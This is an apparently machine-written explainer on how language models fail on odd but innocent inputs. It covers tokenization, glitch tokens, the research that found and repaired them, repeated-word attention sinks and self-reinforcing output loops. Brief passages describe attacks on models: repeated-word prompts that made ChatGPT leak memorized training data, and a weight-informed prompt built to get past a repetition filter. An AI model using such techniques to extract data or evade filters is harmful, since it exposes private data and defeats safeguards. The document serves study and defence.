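# AI failures caused by odd but innocent inputs

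## What an innocent odd input is, and how a language model reads text

Large language models are programs that continue a text one small piece at a time, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Much of the research on how they fail concerns attackers who craft inputs to make a model misbehave, but models also fail on inputs that nobody crafted. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, give an example in which removing a single space changes the answer. When a user writes "fort awesome", a model describes an icon library. When the user writes "fortawesome", the same model describes a game about building forts. The icon library is the relevant answer, since Fort Awesome is a real service that supplies icons for websites, and its web address joins the two words. The likely cause is that "fortawesome" has its own entry in the model's vocabulary but training barely covered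 it.

Stranger inputs can do more damage. A word repeated hundreds of times, a stray divider, a silent recording or an overfull inbox can make a model produce nonsense, leak text, generate text without stopping or lose an instruction, and some inputs crash the server. Newer models still have the problem. Tang and colleagues cite reports from 2025 and 2026 of glitches like the "fortawesome" one in OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-6 and in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

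### What makes an odd input innocent

An innocent odd input is an unusual input that someone sends without meaning to cause a failure and finds without searching for a way to cause one. Whether an input qualifies depends on the sender's intent, how much the sender needs to know about the model, and how much searching came first.

A web designer who wants to learn about icons might ask a chatbot about "fortawesome", a string seen in a browser's address bar. The designer doesn't have to search for the string or know anything about the model's vocabulary, training text or weights (the numbers that training sets). In an optimized attack, the attacker wants a particular failure, often needs access to the model's internals, and may have a computer try thousands of candidates before one works.

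Some inputs meet only part of the definition. Tang and colleagues tested every entry in the vocabularies of ten models, including 128,256 entries for one version of Meta's Llama 3.1, by asking each model to repeat the string, spell it and count its characters. They meant no harm, but their test prompts fall outside the definition because they were searching for troublesome strings. A prankster who copies such a string from a forum hasn't searched and knows nothing about the model, but that input also falls outside the definition because the prankster wants the model to fail.

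Searching for an input matters even when the searcher means well, because it changes what a failure is evidence of. Anyone who tries a hundred thousand strings will find failures that ordinary users might never meet, whereas a failure that a designer stumbles on during a day's work has already happened in ordinary use. The knowledge needed to produce an input also matters, for a similar reason. If only someone with the model's weights could have produced it, the public is unlikely to send it by accident, whatever its author intended.

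Whether an odd input is innocent therefore depends on the sender, not the string. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a paper on finding such strings automatically, warns that attackers could exploit them and that they could cause unintended behaviour in critical applications. Once a trigger is public, anyone can reuse it on purpose. A filter that checks only the text cannot tell an innocent sender from a prankster, but fixing the model to handle the string correctly works for both.

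Oddness needs a word of caution as well. "Fortawesome" does not look odd to a person. It is odd relative to the text on which the model trained, and the sender cannot see that text. Tang and colleagues note that some of these strings closely resemble normal ones, which makes them easy to trigger inadvertently, and that they can turn up in product names, database fields and code. A developer who installs the coding-agent tools of Font Awesome, an icon library, types "FortAwesome" as part of a routine command. (The capitals may change how a model reads the string, so this spelling need not fail where the other does.)

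### From letters to tokens

One space can matter so much because a language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text such as words or parts of words, rather than on letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary.

Most modern tokenizers build that vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a way to compress data. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it for translation programs, which typically had a list of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way to handle a word outside it. Their version starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbours. Common words end up whole, and rare words remain in pieces that also appear elsewhere in the program's training text.

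The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) works through the procedure on a six-word training text, "set new new renew reset renew". The tokenizer splits the text at the spaces and attaches each space to the word after it. With the space shown as a dot, this gives "·new" twice, "·renew" twice, "set" once and "·reset" once. The tokenizer then counts pairs of neighbouring symbols inside these words. The pair "n" and "e" occurs four times, twice in "new" and twice in "renew", so the first merge creates the token "ne". When pairs tie, the example takes the one that comes first.

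| Merge | Pair joined | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n + e | 4 | ne |
| 2 | ne + w | 4 | new |
| 3 | · + r | 3 | ·r |
| 4 | ·r + e | 3 | ·re |
| 5 | · + new | 2 | ·new |
| 6 | ·re + new | 2 | ·renew |
| 7 | s + e | 2 | se |
| 8 | se + t | 2 | set |

To read a new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies these merges in the order it learned them, regardless of how often each pair occurs in the new text. If a user types "renew" in the middle of a sentence, merges 1 and 2 build "new", merges 3 and 4 build "·re", and merge 6 joins the two into the single token "·renew". If the user accidentally types "re new" instead, the result is two tokens, "·re" and "·new", because no merge crosses a word boundary. At the start of a message, where no space comes before it, "renew" becomes the three tokens "r", "e" and "new". A person sees the same word in all three cases,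 once with a typing error, but no two of the token sequences share a token.

"Fortawesome" and "fort awesome" differ in the same way, on a larger scale. According to Jurafsky and Martin, real tokenizers learn tens of thousands of merges from very large collections of text and have vocabularies of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Most English words then become single tokens, but capitalization and spacing can still change how a word is split. In the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, "anyhow" is one token in lower case after a space, but two tokens, "Any" and "how", at the start of a sentence. A sentence from a recipe takes 18 tokens in English and 33 in Spanish, because the tokenizer learned from text that is mostly English.

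Tokenizers usually run the method on bytes, the units in which computers store text. A byte has only 256 possible values, so the tokenizer can encode any string, however odd. The merges can also leave fragments in the vocabulary that never appear by themselves in the training text. In a footnote, Sennrich and colleagues mention "safeguar", which was formed as a step towards "safeguard". Every occurrence in their training text was then merged into the longer word, so the translation program would never have seen the fragment by itself. They found no such fragments in their tests.

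### From tokens to a reply

A token's number is only its position in a list. The model uses it to look up the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. By the figures in the textbook chapter *Tokenizers*, a model the size of Llama 3 8B uses 4,096 numbers per token, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs about 410 million numbers for its embeddings and as many again for choosing the output, all of which have to be set in training. The lookup does not pass on spelling, so nothing in the embedding of "·renew" links it to "new" unless training has put the link there. Which tokens are looked up can affect whether the model gives a relevant answer. When Tang and colleagues replaced the single token for "fortawesome" with other tokens that spell the same letters, the model gave the relevant answer, although the text and the model were unchanged.

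Next, the model has to combine the tokens, since a word means little without its neighbours. Jurafsky and Martin describe the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. Its central operation is attention, a weighted average. For each position in the text, the model computes a query, which works like a description of what that position needs. Every position also has a key, which the model compares with queries, and a value, which carries the content to pass on. The model scores each key against the query and turns the scores into weights:

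weight of token *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)), where *s*ᵢ = *q* · *k*ᵢ / √*d*

Here *q* is the query, *k*ᵢ is the key of token *i*, and *d* is the length of these lists. If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for the position is 0.67 times the first value plus 0.24 times the second plus 0.09 times the third. In a model that writes from left to right, each position uses only itself and the positions before it.

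The lecture notes *Transformers and Attention* point out that the attention weights are never negative and always sum to 1. A position must therefore distribute its full weight among the tokens even when none of them is relevant. If a thousand tokens all score the same, each gets a thousandth of the weight.

The model repeats this operation through many layers, with further calculation in between. At the last position, it produces a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with the same formula. The software then picks either the most probable token or a random one, weighted by the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

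A model normally ends this loop by producing a special end-of-sequence token, which it has learned in training to produce when a reply is complete. If an odd input keeps the probability of that token low, the reply continues until it reaches a limit in the surrounding software. Tang and colleagues set this limit at 64 tokens. Limits for ordinary users have to be far higher, because some requests call for long answers.

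### Turn markers, the system prompt and the context window

A language model receives a chat as one continuous sequence of tokens. Special tokens called turn markers show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. In an example from OpenAI's documentation for Harmony, the format of its open-weight gpt-oss models, markers enclose a question about the weather in San Francisco. An opening marker and the word "assistant" follow, and the model continues from there. Harmony also has a special token for final completion, according to Modal, a cloud-computing company. Without its usual markers, a model can use only the wording to work out whose turn it is.

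XTuner's *Chat Template Description* lists three roles in the conventional chat format: system, user and assistant. The system role holds the system prompt, the instructions that the company running the service puts before the user's first message. For example, the company might tell the model to discuss only its products or never to delete a file without asking. These instructions are tokens in the same sequence as the rest of the text, and they influence the reply through the same attention weights.

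All of this, along with the model's reply, has to fit into the context window, the largest amount of text that a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* says the company's flagship models can hold up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Quality can suffer well before the window is full, because accuracy and recall get worse as the number of tokens grows, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. When a conversation nears the limit, the application may use compaction, in which it holds back the user's next message, asks the model to summarize the conversation so far, and replaces the conversation with the summary. Anthropic acknowledges that the summary may drop details, and these can include instructions.

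### Kinds of harm

The designer who asks about "fortawesome" gets wrong content, which is the mildest harm, and would probably notice it. The same error is harder to spot when software passes the reply straight to a search engine or runs it as code. A second harm is the disclosure of private data, such as a stranger's contact details from the training data. A model can also lose its instructions and still write a reply that reads well. For example, a model that has lost the instruction to ask before deleting files may delete them competently but without asking.

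Wasted computation mainly affects whoever pays for the tokens. Tang and colleagues cite a 2026 bug report from OpenAI's developer forum about ChatGPT 6 repeating tokens in an endless loop, and each of those tokens required another run of the model. An outage affects the most people, because a server that crashes or stalls on one person's input stops answering everyone else too.

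## Glitch tokens: strings the vocabulary contains but training barely covered

The "fortawesome" error comes from how developers build a language model. They first train the tokenizer on one collection of text, which fixes the vocabulary, and then train the model, often on a different collection. A string that is common in the first collection but rare in the second gets its own token, and the model has little chance to learn what that token means. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, blame this mismatch for glitch tokens, the vocabulary entries that a model cannot handle correctly.

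### Why a rare token stays unlearned

An embedding starts as a list of random numbers. During training, the model predicts the next token at each point in a passage, and the training software adjusts the model's numbers, including the embeddings of the tokens in that passage, to make the correct token more probable. Training may adjust a common word's embedding millions of times, but it adjusts the embedding of a token that occurs in three passages only three times.

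Developers usually also apply weight decay, which shrinks the model's numbers slightly at every step. For the embedding of a token that never occurs, decay may be the only change. After *t* steps, what remains of the embedding is

(1 − ηλ)ᵗ × its starting value

where η is the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and λ is the strength of the decay. If ηλ is 0.00003, then 100,000 steps leave about 5% of the starting length. An unusually short embedding is therefore one sign that training missed a token.

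Many models keep a second list of numbers for each token, which they use to score it as a possible next token. Each training step lowers the scores of all the wrong candidates, so these output lists change even for absent tokens. Because a token that never occurs is always a wrong candidate, its output list drifts in much the same direction as those of other absent tokens, until the model almost never produces any of them. When a user asks the model to repeat such a string, the model can neither read it properly nor write it as a single token.

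### From SolidGoldMagikarp to GPT-5

The best-known glitch tokens were found by accident. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) described them in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, after a project at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They were grouping the tokens of two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, by the similarity of their embeddings, and the same peculiar strings kept appearing. In a follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, they explain that these tokens were the closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings, which is roughly where one would expect a token with no learned meaning.

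GPT-3 could not repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the leading space is part of the token), and some of its replies to strings like this insulted Watkins. Many of the strings also made GPT-3 give different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, even though the software always picks the most probable token at that setting and the reply should be the same every time. A plausible reason is that several tokens were almost equally probable, and tiny rounding differences changed which one was picked.

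In a comment on *SolidGoldMagikarp*, a reader traced several of the names to a leaderboard for r/counting, a Reddit community whose members count upwards, one post at a time. The programmer Simon Willison gives another likely case in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. GPT-4 turned " davidjl" into "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL", and a user named davidjl123 had made 163,477 posts in r/counting. If the text used to build the tokenizer included pages like these, but the text used to train the model mostly left them out, a username would get its own token but hardly ever appear in training. This explanation fits the evidence, though only OpenAI can check it against the original data.

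*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a later and larger survey, tested seven models, including GPT-4. Their three tokenizers had 182,517 entries in total, and models had trouble repeating 7,895 of them, about 4.3%. Misspellings and random characters were the most common symptoms. One of the paper's examples could come from a simple typo. OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 described a London game studio when asked about "The Nitrome", but described curry when asked about "TheNitrome".

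DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, has the same weakness. For *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (2025), a researcher set aside the Chinese and broken characters in the model's vocabulary and used two slightly different prompts to ask it to repeat each of the remaining 70,698 tokens. Many of the failures were fragments of longer words, like the "safeguar" that Sennrich and colleagues mention. Asked for "CHANTABILITY", the model wrote "MERCHANTABILITY", presumably because the fragment had appeared in its training data only as the end of that word. Other failures were harder to explain. Asked for "Nameeee", the model wrote arrows, emoji or "MR". DeepSeek's reasoning model r1, which builds on V3, occasionally mistook "Nameeee" for the marker that ends its reasoning and became confused.

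The same search turned up perhaps a hundred non-English tokens, mostly from Cebuano and other languages of the Philippines. "Kasarangang" is Cebuano for "moderate", but the model sometimes replaced it with "°C" or "temperature". The researcher suspects this comes from Cebuano Wikipedia, where the word often describes the weather. These tokens are the most likely in the catalogue to cause failures from innocent input, since a Cebuano speaker who types one is using an ordinary word.

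Glitch tokens in an open model can also reveal those in a closed one. GPT-5 and the open-weight gpt-oss models use closely related tokenizers, so *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) used the gpt-oss embeddings to look for tokens that GPT-5 might mishandle. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The answer was the wrong word but had a similar meaning, which suggests that training had covered the token a little.

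Finke's measurements only partly support the idea that glitch tokens have short embeddings. About 936 of gpt-oss's 201,088 tokens (the total given in OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card) have short embeddings, and nearly all of these are reserved entries or stray bytes, which people do not type as text. Many odd tokens in Abkhaz, Armenian, Gujarati and Thai had unusually long embeddings, and Finke has no firm explanation. When Finke asked models to translate 50 Chinese tokens with long embeddings, GPT-5 recognized some every time and others never. Short embeddings may therefore help identify tokens that training missed but be of little help in finding those it barely covered. One reader objected that many factors affect embedding length and that the weight-decay argument assumes details of OpenAI's training that may not hold.

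A model can reply strangely to a strange string for reasons unrelated to its vocabulary. Claude Opus 5's response to dividers, for example, is not a vocabulary fault, although Tang and colleagues list a report on that model among their glitch-token cases.

### How to search a vocabulary

Land and Bartolo wanted to find glitch tokens without testing every entry. Their method begins with tokens that are certainly unused, such as placeholders that developers reserve for later. It averages the output lists of these tokens to get a reference list *ū*, and then measures how far the output list *u*ᵢ of every other token points away from it:

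*d*ᵢ = 1 − (*u*ᵢ · *ū*) / (‖*u*ᵢ‖ ‖*ū*‖)

Here ‖*u*‖ is the length of a list, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose lists had only two numbers and *ū* were (−3, −4). A token at (−6, −8) points in the same direction as *ū*. The product is 18 + 32 = 50, the lengths are 10 and 5, and the distance is 1 − 50/50 = 0, so this token is a strong candidate for a glitch token. For a token at (4, −3), the product is −12 + 12 = 0 and the distance is 1, so there is no reason to suspect it. In models whose input embeddings are separate from their output lists, the method can use the length of the input embedding instead.

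The ranking only identifies candidates, so Land and Bartolo then prompt the model to repeat each of the top ones. They confirm a token as under-trained if the model's probability of producing it stays below 1%. By this standard, between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary is typically under-trained. For Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta, they tested 639 candidates and confirmed 20.

A token that the ranking overlooks never reaches the prompts, however, and Finke's long embeddings show how that could happen. *GlitchMiner* therefore ranks tokens by the model's behaviour. The program asks the model to repeat a string and supplies the beginning of the reply, up to the opening quotation mark, so that the very next token should be the string itself. It then computes the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a measure of uncertainty:

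*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

If the model gives one token a probability of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.17. If it gives all four 0.25, the entropy is about 1.39.

To save time, the program computes the exact entropy for only some tokens. It starts at one token, takes the 32 with the most similar embeddings, and estimates their entropies from the slope of the entropy at the starting point. It tests the eight with the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest exact entropy, and repeats the process. A token counts as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it under three different prompts.

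After 2,000 tests per model, this entropy search confirmed an average of 980 glitch tokens across ten models, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's embedding ranking. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, the embedding ranking had found more after 1,000 tests (664, against 568 for the entropy search), though fewer after 2,000 (935 against 1,164). An entropy search should also tend to miss tokens that a model misreads with confidence, because a confident mistake has low entropy.

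### How many tokens count

Tang and colleagues tested whole vocabularies and called a token a glitch token if the model failed at least one of three tasks (repeating it, spelling it and counting its characters). By that definition, glitch tokens ranged from 11.86% of the vocabulary in Qwen3.8 27B, a 2026 model from Alibaba, to 19.50% in an older Mistral model. Both figures are more than ten times the share that Land and Bartolo report.

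Three teams have searched versions of Llama 2 7B, which has 32,000 tokens, and their counts of glitch tokens differ enormously, mostly because they defined the term differently. For example, *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) used a single prompt and counted every token that the model did not repeat correctly.

| Search of Llama 2 7B | Tokens tested | What counts as failure | Glitch tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
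| Land and Bartolo | 639 | Probability of the right token below 1% | 20 |
| *GlitchMiner* | 2,000 | Wrong under all three repeat prompts | 532 |
| Fan and colleagues | 31,771 | Wrong under one repeat prompt | 4,743 |

Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 30% and a wrong one 40%. If the software picks the most probable token, the model fails the repeat test. Land and Bartolo would still pass the token, since 30% is far above their 1% limit. Requiring failure under several prompts also removes tokens the model fails on under only one wording. The count also depends on how many tokens are tested. *GlitchMiner* stopped at 2,000, so its count of 532 is a minimum.

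Tang and colleagues also tested entries that the other teams leave out, such as tokens that hold only part of a character. Users don't type partial characters, so some of their glitch tokens could hardly appear alone as a user's input. They also counted a repetition as correct only if it matched exactly, whereas the DeepSeek researcher excluded cases in which the model had only added or dropped a space, or had refused to repeat a slur.

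The spelling and counting tasks are the most disputable part of the definition. If it covers only failures to repeat a token, the shares in the ten models fall to between 6.8% and 9.6%. Tokens that fail only the counting task make up 15% to 29% of the original totals. One reason to include them is that a model can learn a token's spelling only from its training text, so a failure may mean that the text contained too little to learn from. Tang and colleagues add that each model counted correctly for at least 80% of its vocabulary, so most counting failures seem specific to particular tokens.

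Their own figures weaken this argument. The small and large versions of Llama 3.1 share a vocabulary, as do two versions of Google's Gemma 4. If thin coverage were the main cause of a failure, a larger model should do only slightly better on the same tokens.

| Change from smaller to larger model | Cannot repeat | Fails only at counting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 11,733 to 10,049 (−14%) | 5,447 to 2,390 (−56%) |
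| Gemma 4, E4B to 31B | 23,464 to 21,740 (−7%) | 13,135 to 6,485 (−51%) |

Failures to repeat a token are about as common in larger models as in smaller ones, as one would expect if the fault is in the vocabulary. Cases where a model fails only at counting drop by half as size increases, so many of them probably reflect weak counting ability. Repetition is therefore the better test for glitch tokens, and a counting failure by itself is poor evidence of one.

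Even with the repeat test, estimates of how many tokens are glitch tokens vary widely. Land and Bartolo's figure of up to 1% covers tokens that were almost entirely missing from training, while the 7% to 10% from the full-vocabulary tests covers tokens that a model mishandles under at least one wording. Both figures are shares of the vocabulary and don't measure how many everyday messages contain such a token.

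Better training data seems to help. Fan and colleagues counted 2,539 glitch tokens in the first version of Mistral's 7B chat model and 1,020 in the third, and they attribute the drop to larger and broader training text. Progress can also be slow. Tang and colleagues counted 31,040 glitch tokens in Qwen3.6 27B and still found 29,451 in Qwen3.8 27B.

### Glitch tokens in practical tasks

People seldom ask a chatbot to repeat a single odd word, so Tang and colleagues tested whether glitch tokens also cause failures in more realistic requests. They drew 2,000 glitch tokens at random from each of five models and used them in three tasks. The model had to answer a question about something whose name contained the token, copy out a sentence of 15 to 25 tokens, and complete code in which the token named a variable or function. Another AI model judged whether the answers to the questions were relevant,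 and it agreed with human judges on 94% of a sample of 50.

The model failed at least one of the three tasks for 70.7% of the tokens. It gave a relevant answer 43.7% of the time, copied the sentence exactly 39.5% of the time and used the code name correctly 52.6% of the time. It passed all three tasks for the remaining 29.3%, another sign that the definition is broad.

Models make mistakes with ordinary words too, and Tang and colleagues do not report how often models fail these tasks with ordinary tokens. Their repair offers a fairer comparison because it keeps the text the same and changes only the tokens that represent it. After the repair, average accuracy over the three tasks rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. The tokens therefore accounted for at least 22.6 percentage points of the failure rate. The remaining failures could come from tokens that the repair missed or from the difficulty of the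 tasks.

A glitch token can also worsen the model's predictions of the text that follows it. In a separate test, the repair lowered prediction error on the 32 tokens after the glitch token by an average of 3.8%. The effect is modest, but those 32 tokens were identical before and after the repair.

### Why deleting a merge backfires

Developers can remove a glitch token by deleting the merge that creates it, which leaves the string in smaller, better-trained pieces, but this can also break longer tokens built from it. If "rastructure" is a glitch token, for example, deleting its merge also stops the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure", a token that works well. The longer word then reaches the model as three tokens. After this change, Qwen3.8 27B failed the tests on "Infrastructure" that it had passed before.

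The textbook vocabulary of "new", "renew" and "reset" would break in the same way. Without the second merge, which joins "ne" and "w", the tokenizer cannot make "new", so it cannot apply the later merge of "·re" and "new". It then splits "·renew" into "·re", "ne" and "w", although nothing was wrong with "·renew".

When Tang and colleagues deleted the final merge of every glitch token in Qwen3.8 27B, they fixed 40.73% of the glitch tokens and broke 6.48% of the normal ones. Because normal tokens are far more numerous, they fixed roughly 12,000 tokens but broke roughly 14,200. The share of glitch tokens rose from 11.86% to 12.74%, and in Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 17.17% to 18.91%. Deleting earlier merges as well broke even more normal tokens.

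### Retokenization

Tang and colleagues propose a repair called GlitchPatch, which edits the tokenizer's output and leaves its merges unchanged. It replaces the token "rastructure" with other tokens that spell the same letters, but does not replace the token "Infrastructure".

The hard part is to choose the replacement. Splitting a glitch token into single characters or bytes fixed only about half of them in three models, even with no limit on the number of pieces. GlitchPatch instead considers any sequence of normal tokens that spells the string, ranks the options by a cheap estimate, and tries up to eight of them on the model. A candidate must first pass three basic checks. It then gets a score from 12 further prompts:

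*U* = *fixed* / 12 − 2 × (*broken* / *passed before*) − 0.02 × (*added tokens* / 8)

Suppose the original token passes 4 of the 12 prompts, and a candidate that adds two tokens passes 6 of the 8 that the original fails. If the candidate also passes the original 4, it scores 0.5 − 0.005 = 0.495. If it fails one of those 4, it loses 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 and scores −0.005. A candidate must score above 0.05, so failing that one prompt would rule it out. The best candidate must then pass four new prompts before its replacement goes into a table for everyday use.

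Across the ten models, this repaired 85.10% of the glitch tokens on average. It broke no normal tokens, because the table lists only glitch tokens. Accuracy on questions about the words next to a repaired token changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

The table cannot cover glitch tokens that have no alternative spelling in the vocabulary. These are single bytes or other short units, and they make up 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8 27B. The table is also specific to one model and one tokenizer, so a developer has to rebuild it after any further training. That took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

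### Repairs inside the model

Other repairs change what happens inside the model. GlitchProber, from 2024, monitors selected neurons while the model runs and moves abnormal values back towards the range that normal tokens produce. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced GlitchEdit, which blends a glitch token's embedding with those of nearby normal tokens. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference, before the GlitchPatch paper by much the same team. It also introduced GlitchQuiz, the set of tests behind the full-vocabulary counts, and linked glitch tokens to unsafe output, which became much rarer after the repair. The team reported its findings to nine AI providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

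GlitchCleaner, by Fan and colleagues, adds a small trained branch to some of the model's later layers. The branch has less than 0.1% as many parameters as the model, and a gate switches it on only when the input contains a known glitch token. Fan and colleagues chose later layers because the gap between the model's internal values for glitch tokens and for normal tokens grows towards the output.

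Tang and colleagues compared all four repairs on the same ten models, which have about 1.58 million normal tokens between them.

| Repair | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Neuron values during use | 24.63% | 382 | About 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.39% | 182 | None |
| GlitchCleaner | Adds a gated branch | 70.73% | 713 | About 1% |
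| GlitchPatch | Tokens sent to the model | 85.10% | 0 | Under 0.1% |

The comparison comes from Tang and colleagues, who developed GlitchPatch, and the rival methods scored better in another study. Fan and colleagues report that GlitchCleaner fixed 86.88% of glitch tokens and GlitchProber 50.08%. Their figures are not directly comparable with Tang's, because they used five older models and counted only failures to repeat a token. But the choice of tests does not explain the whole difference. When Tang and colleagues dropped spelling and counting from their definition of a glitch token, GlitchPatch still led GlitchCleaner by 82.2% to 68.3%.

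Retokenization has an advantage for a company that already runs a model, because it leaves the weights unchanged and is easy to reverse. However, all four methods repair glitch tokens that someone has already found. A developer training a new model can avoid many glitch tokens by training the tokenizer and the model on matching text. Finke recommends leaving uncommon strings out of the vocabulary. The tokenizer would then split a string like "fortawesome" into pieces that the model was trained on.

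## Repetition in the input and loops in the output

Even a token that training covered thoroughly can cause trouble if the input repeats it enough times. When a user asks a model to repeat a word over and over, the model may do so for a while and then switch to unrelated text. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that such requests could make ChatGPT reveal text memorized from its training data. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced the switch to a particular mechanism in several open-weight models, but they could not explain how it leads to the release of training data.

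### How a run of one word passes for a first token

The attention weights at each position in a model must sum to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. In that case, a trained model puts much of the weight on the first token, whatever that token is. A position that draws attention this way is called an attention sink. Sinks seem to help models write fluently, because they absorb spare weight while adding little to the weighted average that attention computes.

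Yona and colleagues found that models create the sink in two steps. The first attention layer leaves a distinctive mark in the first token's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents a token at a given stage. In one of the next layers, one or two neurons (single units of calculation) respond to the mark by adding very large numbers to the hidden state. These numbers attract attention in later layers. In Llama 2 7B, the neurons are in the second layer.

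The first layer of Llama 2 has no direct signal for which token comes first. When it processes a token, its attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention operation, give little weight to the token itself and more to different tokens. The first token has nothing before it, so all its weight falls on itself. The layer therefore detects a token with no different token before it, which in ordinary text is only the first token.

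A long run of one word has almost the same effect. Suppose a start token with value *b* comes first, followed by *n* copies of a word with value *v*. At the last copy, the attention output is

*w* × *b* + (1 − *w*) × *v*

where *w* is the weight on the start token. It makes no difference how the rest of the weight is spread over the copies, because the average of identical values is that same value. These models encode a token's position only in the queries and keys, so position can shift the weights but cannot make the copies' values differ. If all the tokens get equal weight, *w* is 1/(*n* + 1).

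If *b* = (10, 0) and *v* = (0, 4), a word that stands alone gives exactly (0, 4). With one copy after the start token, the output is (5, 2). With 1,000 copies, it is about (0.01, 3.996). This gives the next layer almost the same input as (0, 4), so the neurons that create the sink respond to the late copies as if each were a first token.

Real models may need more copies than equal weights would suggest, because the heads favour different tokens and the start token probably gets more than its share. If its score is 5 higher than each copy's, *w* is e⁵/(e⁵ + *n*), which is still 0.13 at 1,000 copies and falls to 0.04 at 4,000. Yona and colleagues prove a general version for *k* tokens followed by *n* copies. In a single layer, the attention output at the last copy differs from that of the lone word by at most

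2*rk* exp(δ) / *n*

Here *r* is the length of the longest value list, and δ depends on how far apart the scores can be. Doubling the number of copies halves the limit. The proof extends to any number of layers but does not give the number of copies at which a particular model fails.

Their measurements fit this account. In Llama 2, repeated copies of "the" drew about as much attention as the first token of an ordinary sentence. When "cat", "dog" and two other words were each repeated, the first layer's output moved towards its output for the word alone well before 500 copies. The best evidence is that switching off the sink neurons shrank the large hidden states of both the first token and the repeated ones. That would be hard to explain if repetition worked through some other part of the model.

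It took about 450 copies to create a sink in Llama 1 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B, 1,200 in an early Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. Some words, such as "dust" and "bit", never created a sink in Llama 2. The models also differ in how the first layer detects the first token, so the detailed account above applies only to Llama 2.

Few people type a word a thousand times, but a stuck key or a faulty script could produce such a run. A spreadsheet column with the same entry in every row is less likely to cause this failure because a comma or line break follows each entry. The average then approaches a mixture of the entry's value and the separator's, and never matches what a lone word would give.

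### Different tokens, and a patch

Yona and colleagues found that two different tokens could also produce the large activation in Llama 2 when the same attention head handled both. Different heads handle different groups of tokens, and a head responds to tokens from its own group much as it does to copies of one token. Finding the groups requires access to the model's weights, so a prompt built this way is an optimized attack. It would get past a filter that only checks for repeated words.

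One proposed fix is a patch inside the model that lets only the first position become a sink. The patch records the sink neuron's value at the prompt's second token, where it is normally small, and imposes that value on every later position, including those of the tokens the model generates.

The patch appears to do little harm to performance. On five standard benchmarks, Llama 2's scores changed by between −0.18 and +0.97 percentage points. Mistral's scores fell on all five, by 0.48 to 1.11 points, and Llama 1's fell by 1.83 points on one. Yona and colleagues call the changes negligible, but Mistral's consistent drop may reflect a slight loss of ability. The patch also leaves the averaging unchanged, so a model will still have trouble distinguishing 1,000 copies from 1,001.

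### How an output loop feeds itself

A model can also repeat itself without being asked to, even on an ordinary request. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked four of Google's Gemma 4 models for long factual lists, such as the 88 official constellations. In one run, the smallest model, E2B, got most of the first 47 entries right, then wrote "Volans" for the remaining 41 while the numbering continued. With its reasoning stage turned off, E2B looped in 7 of 8 runs on this request.

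Loops reinforce themselves because the software adds each generated token to the text, so repeated output becomes repeated input. Some attention heads, called induction heads, copy whatever followed earlier occurrences of the current token. If each earlier occurrence gets a score of 3 and 1,000 other tokens get 0, one occurrence receives about 2% of the head's weight, while 50 together receive about 50%. If the same word followed all 50, the head strongly favours that word again. Lazaridis and colleagues cite 2022 work by Xu and colleagues on this reinforcement.

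As repetition becomes more probable, the end-of-sequence token becomes less probable, even if its score stays the same. In the invented example below, a model has just finished a sentence and can repeat it, write a new one or stop. The scores for writing a new sentence and for stopping stay at 2. The score for repeating starts at 0 and rises by 1 with each repeat.

| Repeats so far | Probability of another repeat | Probability of stopping |
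|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 78.7% | 10.7% |
| 6 | 96.5% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 99.5% | 0.2% |

If the software always picks the most probable token, the loop becomes permanent once repetition is the most probable continuation. If it picks tokens randomly instead, it could escape the loop at any step, but the chance of escape keeps shrinking. The result is over-generation, which is output far longer than the request calls for.

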